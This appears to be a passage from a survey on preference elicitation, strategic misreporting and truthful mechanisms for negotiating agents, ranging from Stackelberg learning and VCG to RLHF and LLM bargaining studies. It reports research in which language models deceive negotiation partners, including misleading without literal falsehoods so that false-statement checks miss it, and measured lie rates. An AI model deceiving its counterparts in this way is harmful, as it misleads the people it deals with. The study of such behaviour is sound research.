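People tell each other what matters to them, even though they don't usually send their weights to a program. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson studied how a negotiator could lie about their priorities and still seem fair. They assume that people want deals that look equal and efficient, and that people often expect the other side's interests to be the opposite of their own, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias.

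Gratch and colleagues recommend that a selfish negotiator claim to have the other side's priorities, as A could do by copying B's weights. They call this the fixed-pie lie. Suppose two people divide five goods, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to one of them and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the other. In an honest, equal deal, each gets 10.5 points. If one of them copies the other's ranking, every split appears to give the two of them 15 points in total, so 7.5 each looks fair. The victim gets 7.5 points, but the liar's share is worth 12.75 to the liar. Gratch and colleagues compared lying and honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five issues, and a liar who knew the other side's ranking never did worse than an honest negotiator.

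A lying agent that doesn't know the other side's ranking has to ask about it, and people expect something in return for their answers. The agent can repeat each answer back, for example by saying "I like apples better than oranges as well". Lying too early is risky, because an agent that has claimed to love apples may find that the other side doesn't want them either. In simulations, copying every answer worked best once the agent had learned the full ranking, but an honest agent did better at some earlier points.

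The researchers then asked 75 online participants to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Everyone read a conversation that ended in the same offer, but the other negotiator's statements varied.

| The other negotiator | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the participant's priorities | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Stated its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
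| Asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The lie made the offer look fairer, and participants trusted the liar about as much as the others. But the honest negotiator was also greedy, since it revealed that both sides could gain but made an offer that kept most of the gain for itself. The experiment did not test an honest negotiator who made a fair offer. It also used an imaginary deal and had only about 25 people per group.

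Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing the reverse deal as a simple defence. Suppose A has claimed B's weights and ended up with the car and 2/7 of the studio. B can offer to swap, which would give A 5/7 of the studio and B everything else. If A's claim were true, both deals would be worth 0.5 to A, and A wouldn't mind swapping. Under A's real weights, the swap would cut A's utility from 0.79 to 0.21. If A refuses it, B has good reason to doubt the claim.

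Language models can deceive in a similar way. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes a negotiation over a shared river, in which the researchers told the model playing one country to be deceptive. This country cared most about irrigation but led the other to believe that it cared most about hydropower, which was the other country's priority. It ended up with the higher utility. Because its wording was cautious, it scored only 0.2 on a count of false statements, but it scored 0.72 on a measure of how far the other side's beliefs were from the truth. A check for false statements alone would therefore miss most of this deception.

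In *PieArena* (2026), models often lied more when they bargained over price alone than over several issues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the lie rate was 23.3% with several issues and 50.4% with price alone. One likely reason is that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. But private information doesn't necessarily help a model. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they didn't get a better price.

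### Misleading an agent that is learning how to commit

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before choosing a reply. If the leader doesn't know the follower's utility function, it can try different commitments and learn from the replies.

In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025) apply this idea to a follower with unknown weights. The leader can offer part of its own reward to make an action more attractive, and each acceptance or refusal rules out some of the possible weights. One of their policies compares an offer's immediate value with what a successful offer would be worth over all the remaining rounds. They prove that this policy converges to the best possible offer if the number of rounds is unlimited. The proof assumes that the follower is myopic, meaning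 it always takes the option that is better for it now.

A commuter who thinks ahead can exploit such a leader. Suppose an agent's user takes a taxi every morning, and the agent invites a second commuter to share it for a contribution of f. This commuter has w = 0.9 and usually takes the train. The train is worth −7.5 to them and the shared taxi is worth −0.9f − 1, so sharing is better for any f up to 7.22. The agent knows only that this limit is between 5 and 10, and each day it asks for the midpoint of the remaining range.

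It first offers 7.50, which the commuter honestly refuses, and then 6.25. If the commuter accepts this and keeps answering honestly, the agent will raise its price until it is just below 7.22, and the commuter will gain almost nothing. If the commuter refuses, they lose 0.88 that morning, but the next offer is 5.63. Accepting that gives them 1.44 per trip, and they can keep the price there by refusing every later increase. The agent then infers a weight that fits all the answers but is too high.

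Learning while acting gives agents a reason to hide or misstate their preferences, because every choice also serves as a report of them. Deception leaves the follower worse off only while the leader is learning, and the follower then benefits for as long as the leader uses what it learned. In an ordinary survey, by contrast, a false answer may have no effect on what the person gets.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a leader can lose. The leader is a guard who divides their time between two targets. The guard loses 1 if an attack succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 at the first target and 1 at the second. If the attacker replies honestly, the guard learns to protect the first target 75% of the time and the second 25%. Attacking either target is then worth an average of 0.75 to the attacker. By the usual assumption that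 ties are broken in the leader's favour, the attacker chooses the first, and the guard loses an average of 0.25.

The attacker can instead behave as if both targets were worth 1. The guard then protects each target half the time, and an attack on the first target is worth 1.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the defender. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result against any attacker. The defender could have worked out this strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

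In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove that, for general Stackelberg games, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin utility, and can efficiently compute fake payoffs that do this. The follower replies in a way that makes every other commitment look worse for the leader. In one of their examples, a follower that would earn α by replying honestly, where α can be arbitrarily close to zero, earns 1 by faking its payoffs.

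These results assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs and keeps up the pretence forever. They also ignore any payoff the follower loses by pretending during learning. Keeping its payoffs secret may not protect the leader for long, because a patient follower can discover them by experimenting, as *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes.

The leader can use the pretence against the follower. If the guard protects the second target 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who really valued both targets equally would attack the second. An impostor has to do the same to avoid discovery and gets only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from honesty. However, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that even approximating the leader's best policy is intractable in their general model, unless P = NP.

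More recent results are more favorable to learning. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that a leader can improve its average utility by learning even from a fully strategic follower. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits how much the follower can distort what the leader observes, and finds a simple learning rule whose worst-case regret grows at the lowest possible rate.

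Deception can even help the leader. In an example from the second of these papers, the follower's manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates. The study of imitation gives a simpler example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect while the other cooperates. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, and acts accordingly, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1 instead of −2.

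### When silence costs the silent party

If the two freelancers reveal nothing and divide everything equally, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.7. They can avoid this loss without revealing their exact weights. If A says only that the car matters more and B says only that the studio does, the program can give each of them what they prefer, and each gets 0.7.

An agent can lose by reporting which item it prefers but not how strongly. Suppose agent A's weights are 0.9 for the car and 0.1 for the studio, and agent B's are 0.6 and 0.4. If both report only that they prefer the car, an equal division of both items gives each a utility of 0.5. If both report their exact weights, A gets 5/6 of the car, and B gets the rest of the car and all of the studio. A's utility rises to 0.75, while B's stays at 0.5.

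In real negotiations, staying silent about preferences also preserves the fixed-pie bias. Each side keeps assuming that the other wants the same things, so neither proposes the trade that would help both. Gratch and colleagues add that withholding information undermines trust, though the silent negotiator in their experiment scored no lower on trust than the others. People often deal with the risk of disclosure by revealing a preference only if the other side does the same. The next section covers rules that can make honesty safer.

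### Announcing actions instead of utilities

Agents can also coordinate by announcing what they will do, without saying how they value the results. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, using the five small games from the section on estimating utilities, two slightly changed. As before, player 1 wants a high sum of squares, player 2 wants a high product, and two of the games have no Nash equilibrium.

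In each round one player leads and the other follows, and they swap roles for the next round. The researchers compared players who didn't communicate with players using four protocols:

- **Cooperative action communication:** The leader announces its next action and has to play it. The follower adjusts its policy towards a good reply before acting. Each player uses the same policy in both roles, which limits how far it can exploit the other.
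- **Self-interested action communication:** The leader again announces a binding action, but each player learns one policy for leading and a separate reply to every possible announcement.
- **Cooperative policy communication:** The leader announces the probabilities of its actions instead of a single action.
- **Optional communication:** The leader first learns whether to announce anything, and then uses one of the other three protocols if it does.

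Each experiment ran for 5,000 rounds and 100 trials. In the games with equilibria, the two cooperative protocols sped up learning. In the games without one, players reached a compromise with average rewards of (2, 2) even without communication, and the protocols kept them closer to it.

In the game with two equilibria, self-interested players often alternated between (4, 1), which player 1 prefers, and (3, 2), which player 2 prefers, because each leader announced the action that led to the equilibrium it preferred. The average reward is (3.5, 1.5), worth 14.5 to player 1 and 5.25 to player 2, so each player gets something between what the two equilibria offer it. Neither player can gain by changing its part of the cycle alone, which makes this a cyclic Nash equilibrium. Röpke and colleagues believe they were the first to observe one in this kind of game.

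When communication was optional, it emerged even among self-interested players. In the games with equilibria, some pairs used it to coordinate their turns, while others ended up always or never communicating, depending on what had worked early on. In the games without an equilibrium, player 1 eventually communicated about 80% of the time and player 2 about 20%. Player 2 already gets its best result from (2, 2) without communicating, so an announcement can only put that at risk. Player 1 benefits from communicating at first because player 2 hasn't yet learned the best replies. Once it has, communicating and staying silent give the same result, so the players have no reason to change their habits. The 80% therefore partly reflects the benefit early in training, and doesn't show that player 1 still gains from communicating.

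An announced action is binding, unlike the reports in the freelancers' example, so the leader cannot lie about it. The utility functions also remain private. Announcing actions is enough for players who only have to coordinate on actions they already know. But when a commuter's agent announces "train", another agent still has to find out some other way that the user would happily share a taxi for 7.

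## Rules that reward honest reports

The freelancers in the previous section could gain by misreporting because of the rule that turned their reports into a division. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead to a good outcome for the group even when people pursue their own interests. A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

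### Paying for the effect on others

Suppose two users have to share one travel plan. The table gives the value of each plan to each user, in money.

| | Cheap plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 6 | 2 |
| User 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

The mechanism picks the plan with the highest total, which is the fast one, and charges each user for the loss they cause the other. Without user 2, user 1 would have had the cheap plan, so user 2 pays 6 − 2 = 4. User 1 pays nothing, because user 2 would have had the fast plan anyway. This leaves user 1 with 2 and user 2 with 4.

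User 2 can't lower the payment of 4 by reporting a lower value, because it depends only on user 1's report. If user 2 reports less than 7 for the fast plan, the cheap plan wins, and user 2 pays nothing but gets only 3. User 1 can make the cheap plan win by claiming it is worth more than 7, but would then pay for user 2's loss of 8 − 3 = 5, which leaves 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 2.

The same argument works for any number of users and plans. Each user receives their own true value for the chosen plan, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount that their own report can't change. If they report honestly, the mechanism chooses the plan that maximises this total. Economists call this the VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) states a version of the theorem in which payments that make honest reporting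 optimal exist whenever the algorithm minimises an affine function of the participants' costs, meaning a weighted sum of the costs plus a term that the reports don't affect.

User 2's payment can't go to user 1. If it did, user 1 could claim that the cheap plan is worth 6.9. The fast plan would still win, by 10 to 9.9, and user 1 would collect 4.9 instead of 4. The mechanism also measures every value in money, so people who can afford to pay more have more influence.

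### Payments with several objectives

The VCG mechanism still works when each plan yields a reward vector, as long as users can express their utilities in money. Users with linear utility can do this by dividing their utility by their weight on cost. The designer can also have its own objectives.

*Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance* (Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) studies a road authority that wants good roads, little disruption to traffic and low costs. Independent contractors do the repairs, and only they know what the work costs them. Suppose, for example, that contractors A and B can each work in June or July. A's costs are 5 in June and 9 in July, and B's are 5 in June and 7 in July. If both work in the same month, they cause 6 hours of traffic delay.

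| Plan | Total cost | Delay | Best if an hour of delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in June | 10 | 6 | Less than 1/3 |
| A in June, B in July | 12 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

The other two plans are dominated, so these two form a convex coverage set. Whatever cost the authority puts on delay, there are payments that give the contractors no reason to misreport, because the authority would always be minimising their costs plus a term for delay. It can therefore collect the reports, compute the coverage set and choose its weights afterwards.

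However, the reports must not influence that choice. Suppose the authority will avoid the delay if it can keep the total cost within 13, and will otherwise ignore delay. With honest reports, B works in July at a cost of 7. If B claims that July would cost 9, the cheapest plan without delay appears to cost 14, so the authority ignores delay. Both contractors then work in June, and B's cost falls to 5 with nothing to pay.

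Because repairs often take longer than planned, Scharpff and colleagues use a dynamic version of VCG, in which contractors pay in every period for the expected loss they cause the others. Honesty is then each contractor's best choice on average at every step, as long as the others are honest too and the plan is optimal. If the program produces a plan that is good but not optimal, a contractor may gain from a false report that happens to lead to a better plan. Scharpff and colleagues therefore use only exact planning methods, which can't handle very large road networks.

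Truthful mechanisms also exist for some non-linear utilities. *Utilitarian mechanism design for multi-objective optimization* (Grandoni, Krysta and colleagues, 2010) covers problems where one objective is optimized while the others stay within fixed limits, like the commuter's spending limit of 15. For example, a company may want to connect several sites as cheaply as possible without exceeding a total length of cable.

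These mechanisms can use a suboptimal plan because they rely on monotone algorithms, in which a supplier that lowers its price never loses its place in the plan. The mechanism can then pay each chosen supplier the highest price at which it would still have been chosen. A supplier's own price affects whether it gets the work but not how much it is paid for it, so it has no reason to exaggerate its costs. Grandoni and colleagues match the best approximation guarantees known for algorithms that aren't designed to encourage honest reports, so requiring truthfulness doesn't worsen the best known guarantees.

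### Reporting an estimate

All these mechanisms require exact values. Users who can't state their utility function can't report it truthfully, however well the rules reward honesty, so an agent acting for them can only report an estimate.

Suppose user 2's agent thinks the fast plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. If it reports the average of 8, the fast plan wins and the user gets 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If it cautiously reports 4, the cheap plan wins and the user gets only 3. Under VCG payments, an agent that cares about its user's average result does best by reporting the expected value given everything it knows, which is a reasonable definition of honesty for an unsure agent.

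The payments also give the agent a reason to ask its user. If the answer is 12, the fast plan leaves the user with 8. If the answer is 4, the cheap plan wins and leaves the user with 3. The average is 5.5, so asking is worth 1.5 to user 2. The two users together also gain 1.5, because their average total value rises from 10 to 11.5. The agent therefore has an incentive to ask whenever the answer is worth more to the group than the trouble of answering.

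The agent has to work out what a minute is worth in money at each possible weight, then average those values. With the five equally likely weights from the earlier example, a minute is worth 1 at the average weight, but its average value is about 2.6. An agent that reported the value at the average weight would unintentionally understate its user's interest in speed, and the other participants couldn't tell this mistake from a lie.

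### Voting without payments

In many settings, payments are impractical or unacceptable. Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that books shared transport for them. Each votes for one option, and the assistant breaks ties at random. The first colleague values the taxi at 0.5, the train at 0.4 and the shuttle at 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for the train and one for the shuttle. If the first colleague votes honestly for the taxi, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. They do better by voting for the train, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to them.

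A cleverer voting rule can't solve this problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that use no randomness, can produce at least three outcomes, and let voters rank those outcomes in any order. The only such rule under which honesty is always best is a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. These can make honesty best without a permanent dictator, for example by following a voter drawn at random, but they remain very limited.

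The theorem no longer applies if some preferences can be ruled out. VCG payments, for example, assume that everyone would rather pay less. Another case is a choice along a line, where each person prefers options closer to their favourite. Suppose three people who share a car want to leave at 7:30, 8:00 and 9:00. If the rule picks the average, which is 8:10, the third person can move it to 9:00 by claiming to want 11:30. If it picks the median, which is 8:00, the third person can't make it any later.

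### Assistance for several people

Fickinger and colleagues extend assistance games to a robot that watches several people work and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each demonstration influences what the robot does, much like a vote, so Gibbard's theorem applies too.

A common way to learn from demonstrations is to make the robot's behaviour match their average. Suppose one person wants a household robot to spend 30% of its time in the kitchen and another wants 60%. If both demonstrate honestly, it spends 45% there, but the second person can get the 60% they want by demonstrating 90%. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated tasks, so a task's complexity doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

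Their remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Suppose the three colleagues vote by making a trip themselves, and each cares as much about this trip as about the one the assistant will book. For the colleague who prefers the taxi, taking it is now worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and taking the train is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so honesty is better. For three options whose values sum to one, such consequences reduce the share of possible sets of values that give a person a reason to lie in some situation from a third to a ninth.

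Let β be the importance of the demonstration relative to the robot's later action, M the largest possible reward, and γ the smallest loss from choosing something other than one's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is best under any rule if β is greater than M/γ. For a single choice, this is because a lie loses at least βγ and gains at most M. The condition can be very demanding. In their simulated grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100, but β is small for a robot that watches someone for an afternoon and then works for years.

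Honest demonstrations can also reveal too little. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot work with each person in turn and reward people only for actions they haven't chosen before. People who prefer their rewards sooner will then reveal their whole ranking of the actions. But rankings don't show how strong a preference is, so the proposal guarantees only a limit on the ratio of the best possible total to the robot's expected total. This limit grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of actions.

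### Feedback from people who disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. When those people want different things, a common goal is to maximise the sum of their utilities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can exploit this goal.

In a simple example, two people train a chatbot by comparing its answers. One cares only about brevity, and the other only about good sources. The chatbot can give answer a, which scores 0.5 on both, or b, which scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both people compare answers honestly, the chatbot learns to give a, because its total score is 1 and b's is 0.75. If the first person instead responds as if they disliked sources as much as they like brevity, the two people's weights on sources cancel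 out. Only brevity then counts, so the chatbot learns to give b. The first person gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

People's comparisons contain random errors, so Kleine Buening and colleagues have to define honesty in a way that allows for them. A person is honest if their answers, including mistakes, follow the logistic choice model with their true weights, and dishonest if they answer according to different weights. The definition leaves out people who change individual answers afterwards, since they might be correcting a mistake rather than manipulating the result.

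Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can fall far short of the best possible total value. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either follow one person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows one person out of k, who values x at 1 and y at almost 1, while everyone else values x at 0 and y at 1. The method picks x, for a total of 1, although y would give almost k. With ten people, the method therefore achieves only about a tenth of the best possible total in the worst case, however much feedback they give.

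Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does better under additional assumptions. It estimates each person's weights and takes the median for each feature of the output. It then judges each policy by its worst plausible result, to allow for errors in the estimates. With k people, d features and n comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss compared with the best policy has one part that shrinks with √(d/k) and another that grows with k√(d/n). If the number of people doubles, each person must therefore make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

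The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two people put a weight of 0.1 on a feature and a third puts −1 on it, the median is 0.1, although the sum is −0.8. The guarantee relies on the median of many people's weights being close to their average.

A more serious restriction is that the model must be able to set each feature independently of the others. In the example, the chatbot would need an answer that scores 0.75 on brevity and 0.5 on sources, which would satisfy both people. The method can settle disagreements about whether more of a feature is good or bad. But if everyone wants more of every objective, assuming independence removes the conflict that makes trade-offs necessary, such as a commuter's choice between a cheap train and a fast taxi.

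### Revealing a preference only on conditions

Payments that reward honest reports can add up to more than the participants pay in. Suppose one commuter has booked a taxi and would accept 4 to share it, and another would pay up to 7 for the seat. Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's cost of 4 and the seller receives the buyer's value of 7, so somebody else has to supply the missing 3.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this is a general problem when one buyer and one seller each know only their own value and the possible values overlap. No rule can make every worthwhile trade happen while also keeping honesty in both sides' interest, letting either side refuse, and using no outside money. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, which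 loses about 16% of the possible gain.

The theorem assumes that claims about values can't be checked. If the agents could prove their values, they could split the gain and trade at 5.5. But if the buyer first proves that its value is 7, without any conditions, it gives the seller a reason to ask for 6.99.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can disclose private information conditionally. For example, the buyer's agent could commit to revealing its limit only if the seller's agent has committed to revealing its own and trading at the midpoint. They prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes can be equilibria, that gives conditions under which the agents can reach an outcome that is efficient given everyone's actual private information, without a mediator. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional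 information revelation* (2022), explores cases where conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

The agents in this theory are computer programs that can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe how such programs could disclose information conditionally, in equilibria where no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different program. In the taxi example, the commitments have to be binding and the seller's agent has to be able to verify the buyer's limit of 7. Otherwise the buyer could claim a false limit of 5. Seeing another agent's code may not be enough if the agent is a language model, because reading its instructions and weights doesn't reliably show what it will do with the information. The agents also have to agree on a split, since a price of 4.50 would be just as efficient as 5.50.

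### When language models make the reports

Some truthful rules work without payments because each participant cares only about their own result. In deferred acceptance, for example, each student applies to their favourite school. Every school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A school can replace the student it has kept if one it ranks higher applies later, so students lose nothing by trying their favourite first. Under the Boston mechanism, schools' acceptances are final. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so they may gain by not listing their real favourite first.

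*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models respond to these rules as the theory predicts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for five applicants choosing among five places. The study covered three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and five sets of preferences, with 100 trials for each combination. The agents all knew everyone's preferences, which makes strategic lying easier.

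The table compares the models' honesty with that of people in earlier experiments. The first two rows cover two sets of preferences under which an applicant could gain by lying in the efficiency-adjusted version. That version cancels some provisional acceptances that end up blocking other applicants without helping anyone. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose one at a time in random order.

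| Rule | Honesty always best? | Honest reports by models | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The models were more honest than people under all three rules, though the comparison for random serial dictatorship is rougher because people had received different instructions. Unlike people, the models were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted version, as theory predicts. They often lied under the Boston mechanism, and the lies often got them a better place. Their lies under the efficiency-adjusted version frequently backfired.

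Top trading cycles, in which applicants exchange their priorities at different schools, didn't fit the pattern. Honesty is always best under this rule, but Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Both models were also less honest on average when the same problem was about jobs rather than schools or nurseries, an effect that came mainly from GPT-5.2. A proof that honesty is best doesn't guarantee that a language model will be honest, because the model may misunderstand the rule or react to irrelevant details.

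The rules still improved the results. Hoshino and colleagues call a matching stable if no applicant and employer or school would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the models negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, they never reached stable matchings in more than 60% of trials. Free negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and with one set of preferences it produced stable matchings in almost every trial for some models and settings.

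Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may understand complicated rules better. The models sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They may have been recalling textbook advice, which would help less with a newly invented rule. The task also gave every model a complete ranking, so a model could report honestly by copying it. An agent that is still learning about its user would have to guess some of the places in that ranking.

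## Agents that negotiate for people they are still learning about

An agent that negotiates for a person may have to learn what its user wants and estimate what the other side will accept while it is making offers. A mistake in any of these tasks can lead to the same bad deal. In the previous section's taxi example, a seller would accept 4 for a seat and a buyer would pay up to 7. Suppose the buyer's agent agrees to pay 6.90. It may have thought the seat was worth 9 to its user, it may have thought the seller would take no less than 6.90, or it may have told the seller about the limit of 7. In each case the user gains only 0.10, compared with 1.50 at the midpoint price of 5.50, and the price alone doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

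### Asking the user between offers

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, give a rule for deciding, before each offer, whether to question the user first. For every possible deal, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the deal's utility to its user and an estimate of how likely the other side is to accept. It then goes through these steps:

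1. Plan which deals to offer in the remaining rounds if the other side keeps refusing. The agent builds the plan by repeatedly adding the deal that most improves the expected result, and puts the deals with the highest expected utility first.
2. For each question it could ask and each possible answer, work out the best plan after that answer.
3. Average the expected results over the possible answers, and subtract the cost of interrupting the user.
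4. If the best question beats the current plan, ask it, update the distributions and return to step 1. Otherwise, make the first offer in the plan.

Baarslag and Kaisers prove that an agent can find the best plan by adding deals one at a time, without comparing every possible sequence of offers.

In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour on behalf of a user called Alice. It can offer part of her battery's capacity now, which has a known utility, or some energy in 15 minutes, whose utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the battery deal has a utility of 0.7 and the neighbour would accept each deal with probability 1/2. The later delivery has an expected utility of 0.75, so the agent plans to offer it first, then the battery if the neighbour refuses. The plan's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55.

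The agent could first ask Alice whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says yes, the plan stays the same and is worth about 0.613. If she says no, the later delivery has an expected utility of only 0.625, so the agent should offer the battery first, which is worth about 0.506. The average is 0.559, about 0.009 more than the agent would expect without asking.

The question's value depends on the neighbour as well as on Alice. Her answer can change only the order of the two offers, and the order matters only if the neighbour would accept both. If the neighbour would accept each deal one time in ten, the question is worth 0.0004. If there is time for only one offer, the question is worth 0.019, because the agent must then choose between the deals. An agent with a poor estimate of what the other side will accept will therefore ask its user too many questions or too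 few.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule on three scenarios from a competition for negotiating agents, with ten offers per negotiation. It did better than agents that asked the questions with the least predictable answers, however much utility each question took away. An unpredictable answer is useless if it concerns a deal the other side would never accept. The rule also did significantly better than asking nothing whenever a question took away less than 6% of the highest possible utility.

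The simulated user always told the truth. The other side made no offers, and the agents knew how likely that side was to accept each deal. One agent also knew the user's true utilities, so the experiment could measure how much utility the other agents lost by not knowing them. It couldn't show what happens when an agent also misjudges the other side.

Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, also let the agent choose the threshold in its question. In Alice's case, the best question is whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.7, the utility of the battery deal. Using this threshold raises the question's value from 0.009 to 0.010. They also prove that a question has no value if neither answer would change the deal's place in the plan. In ten competition scenarios with 11 to 1,001 possible deals, the method improved slightly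 on a faster version of the original rule, but it became slow when there were many deals.

The agents in this experiment wrongly assumed that the other side might accept any deal it valued at all, when it refused everything outside its top quarter. Every agent made this mistake, so the results don't show how much it hurt their performance. Mohammad and Nakadai mention two other weaknesses. The method assumes that the other side never walks away, and the agent learns nothing about similar deals from its user's answer about one deal. For example, an agent that learns its user likes leaving at 8:00 for a fare of 5 doesn't infer that they would probably also like leaving at 8:05.

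In a 2019 survey, Rădulescu and colleagues described negotiating and learning in parallel as unexplored. The methods above had begun to combine the two, but their experiments only tested learning about the user. Later work has mostly improved the model of the user. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, built a Gaussian process into the negotiation plan, so an answer about one deal can inform the agent about others. In 2024, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, described the user's utility with a limited set of unknown numbers, such as weights, and looked for the questions that most reduce uncertainty about them, though these don't necessarily lead to the best deal.

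### Markets run by agents

In 2026 several studies tested language models that negotiate for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had them trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents with $100 each then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system. The agents couldn't consult their users once trading began. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

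Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus charged $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

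The employees hardly noticed the difference, and rated deals by Opus and Haiku as equally fair. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. Alternatively, the employees may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

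Each person's single interview was used in all four markets, so the price gap came from how the models used the same information. The prices don't show whether Haiku misjudged the other side or gave too much away. The interviews also missed some preferences. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned, which asking the user first might have prevented. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small amounts, so a market of strangers could produce larger losses.

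Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the agents'. After a five-minute chat, agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their users, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

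The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their users. Anthropic also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions. Project Swap gives the best evidence so far that misreading the user can do more harm than bargaining badly. However, colleagues who swap books have little reason to exploit each other, and bargaining mistakes would probably matter more in the sale of a car.

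### Revealing the user's limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents respect their users' privacy and ask for consent. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as claiming a refund or selling to a stranger. A simulated user tells the agent the minimum terms it may accept and a higher level above which it may accept without asking. Some users also name a fact to keep secret or documents that the agent may share only with permission. Asking for approval takes the agent one turn. In 30% of situations, the user raises the minimum during the negotiation.

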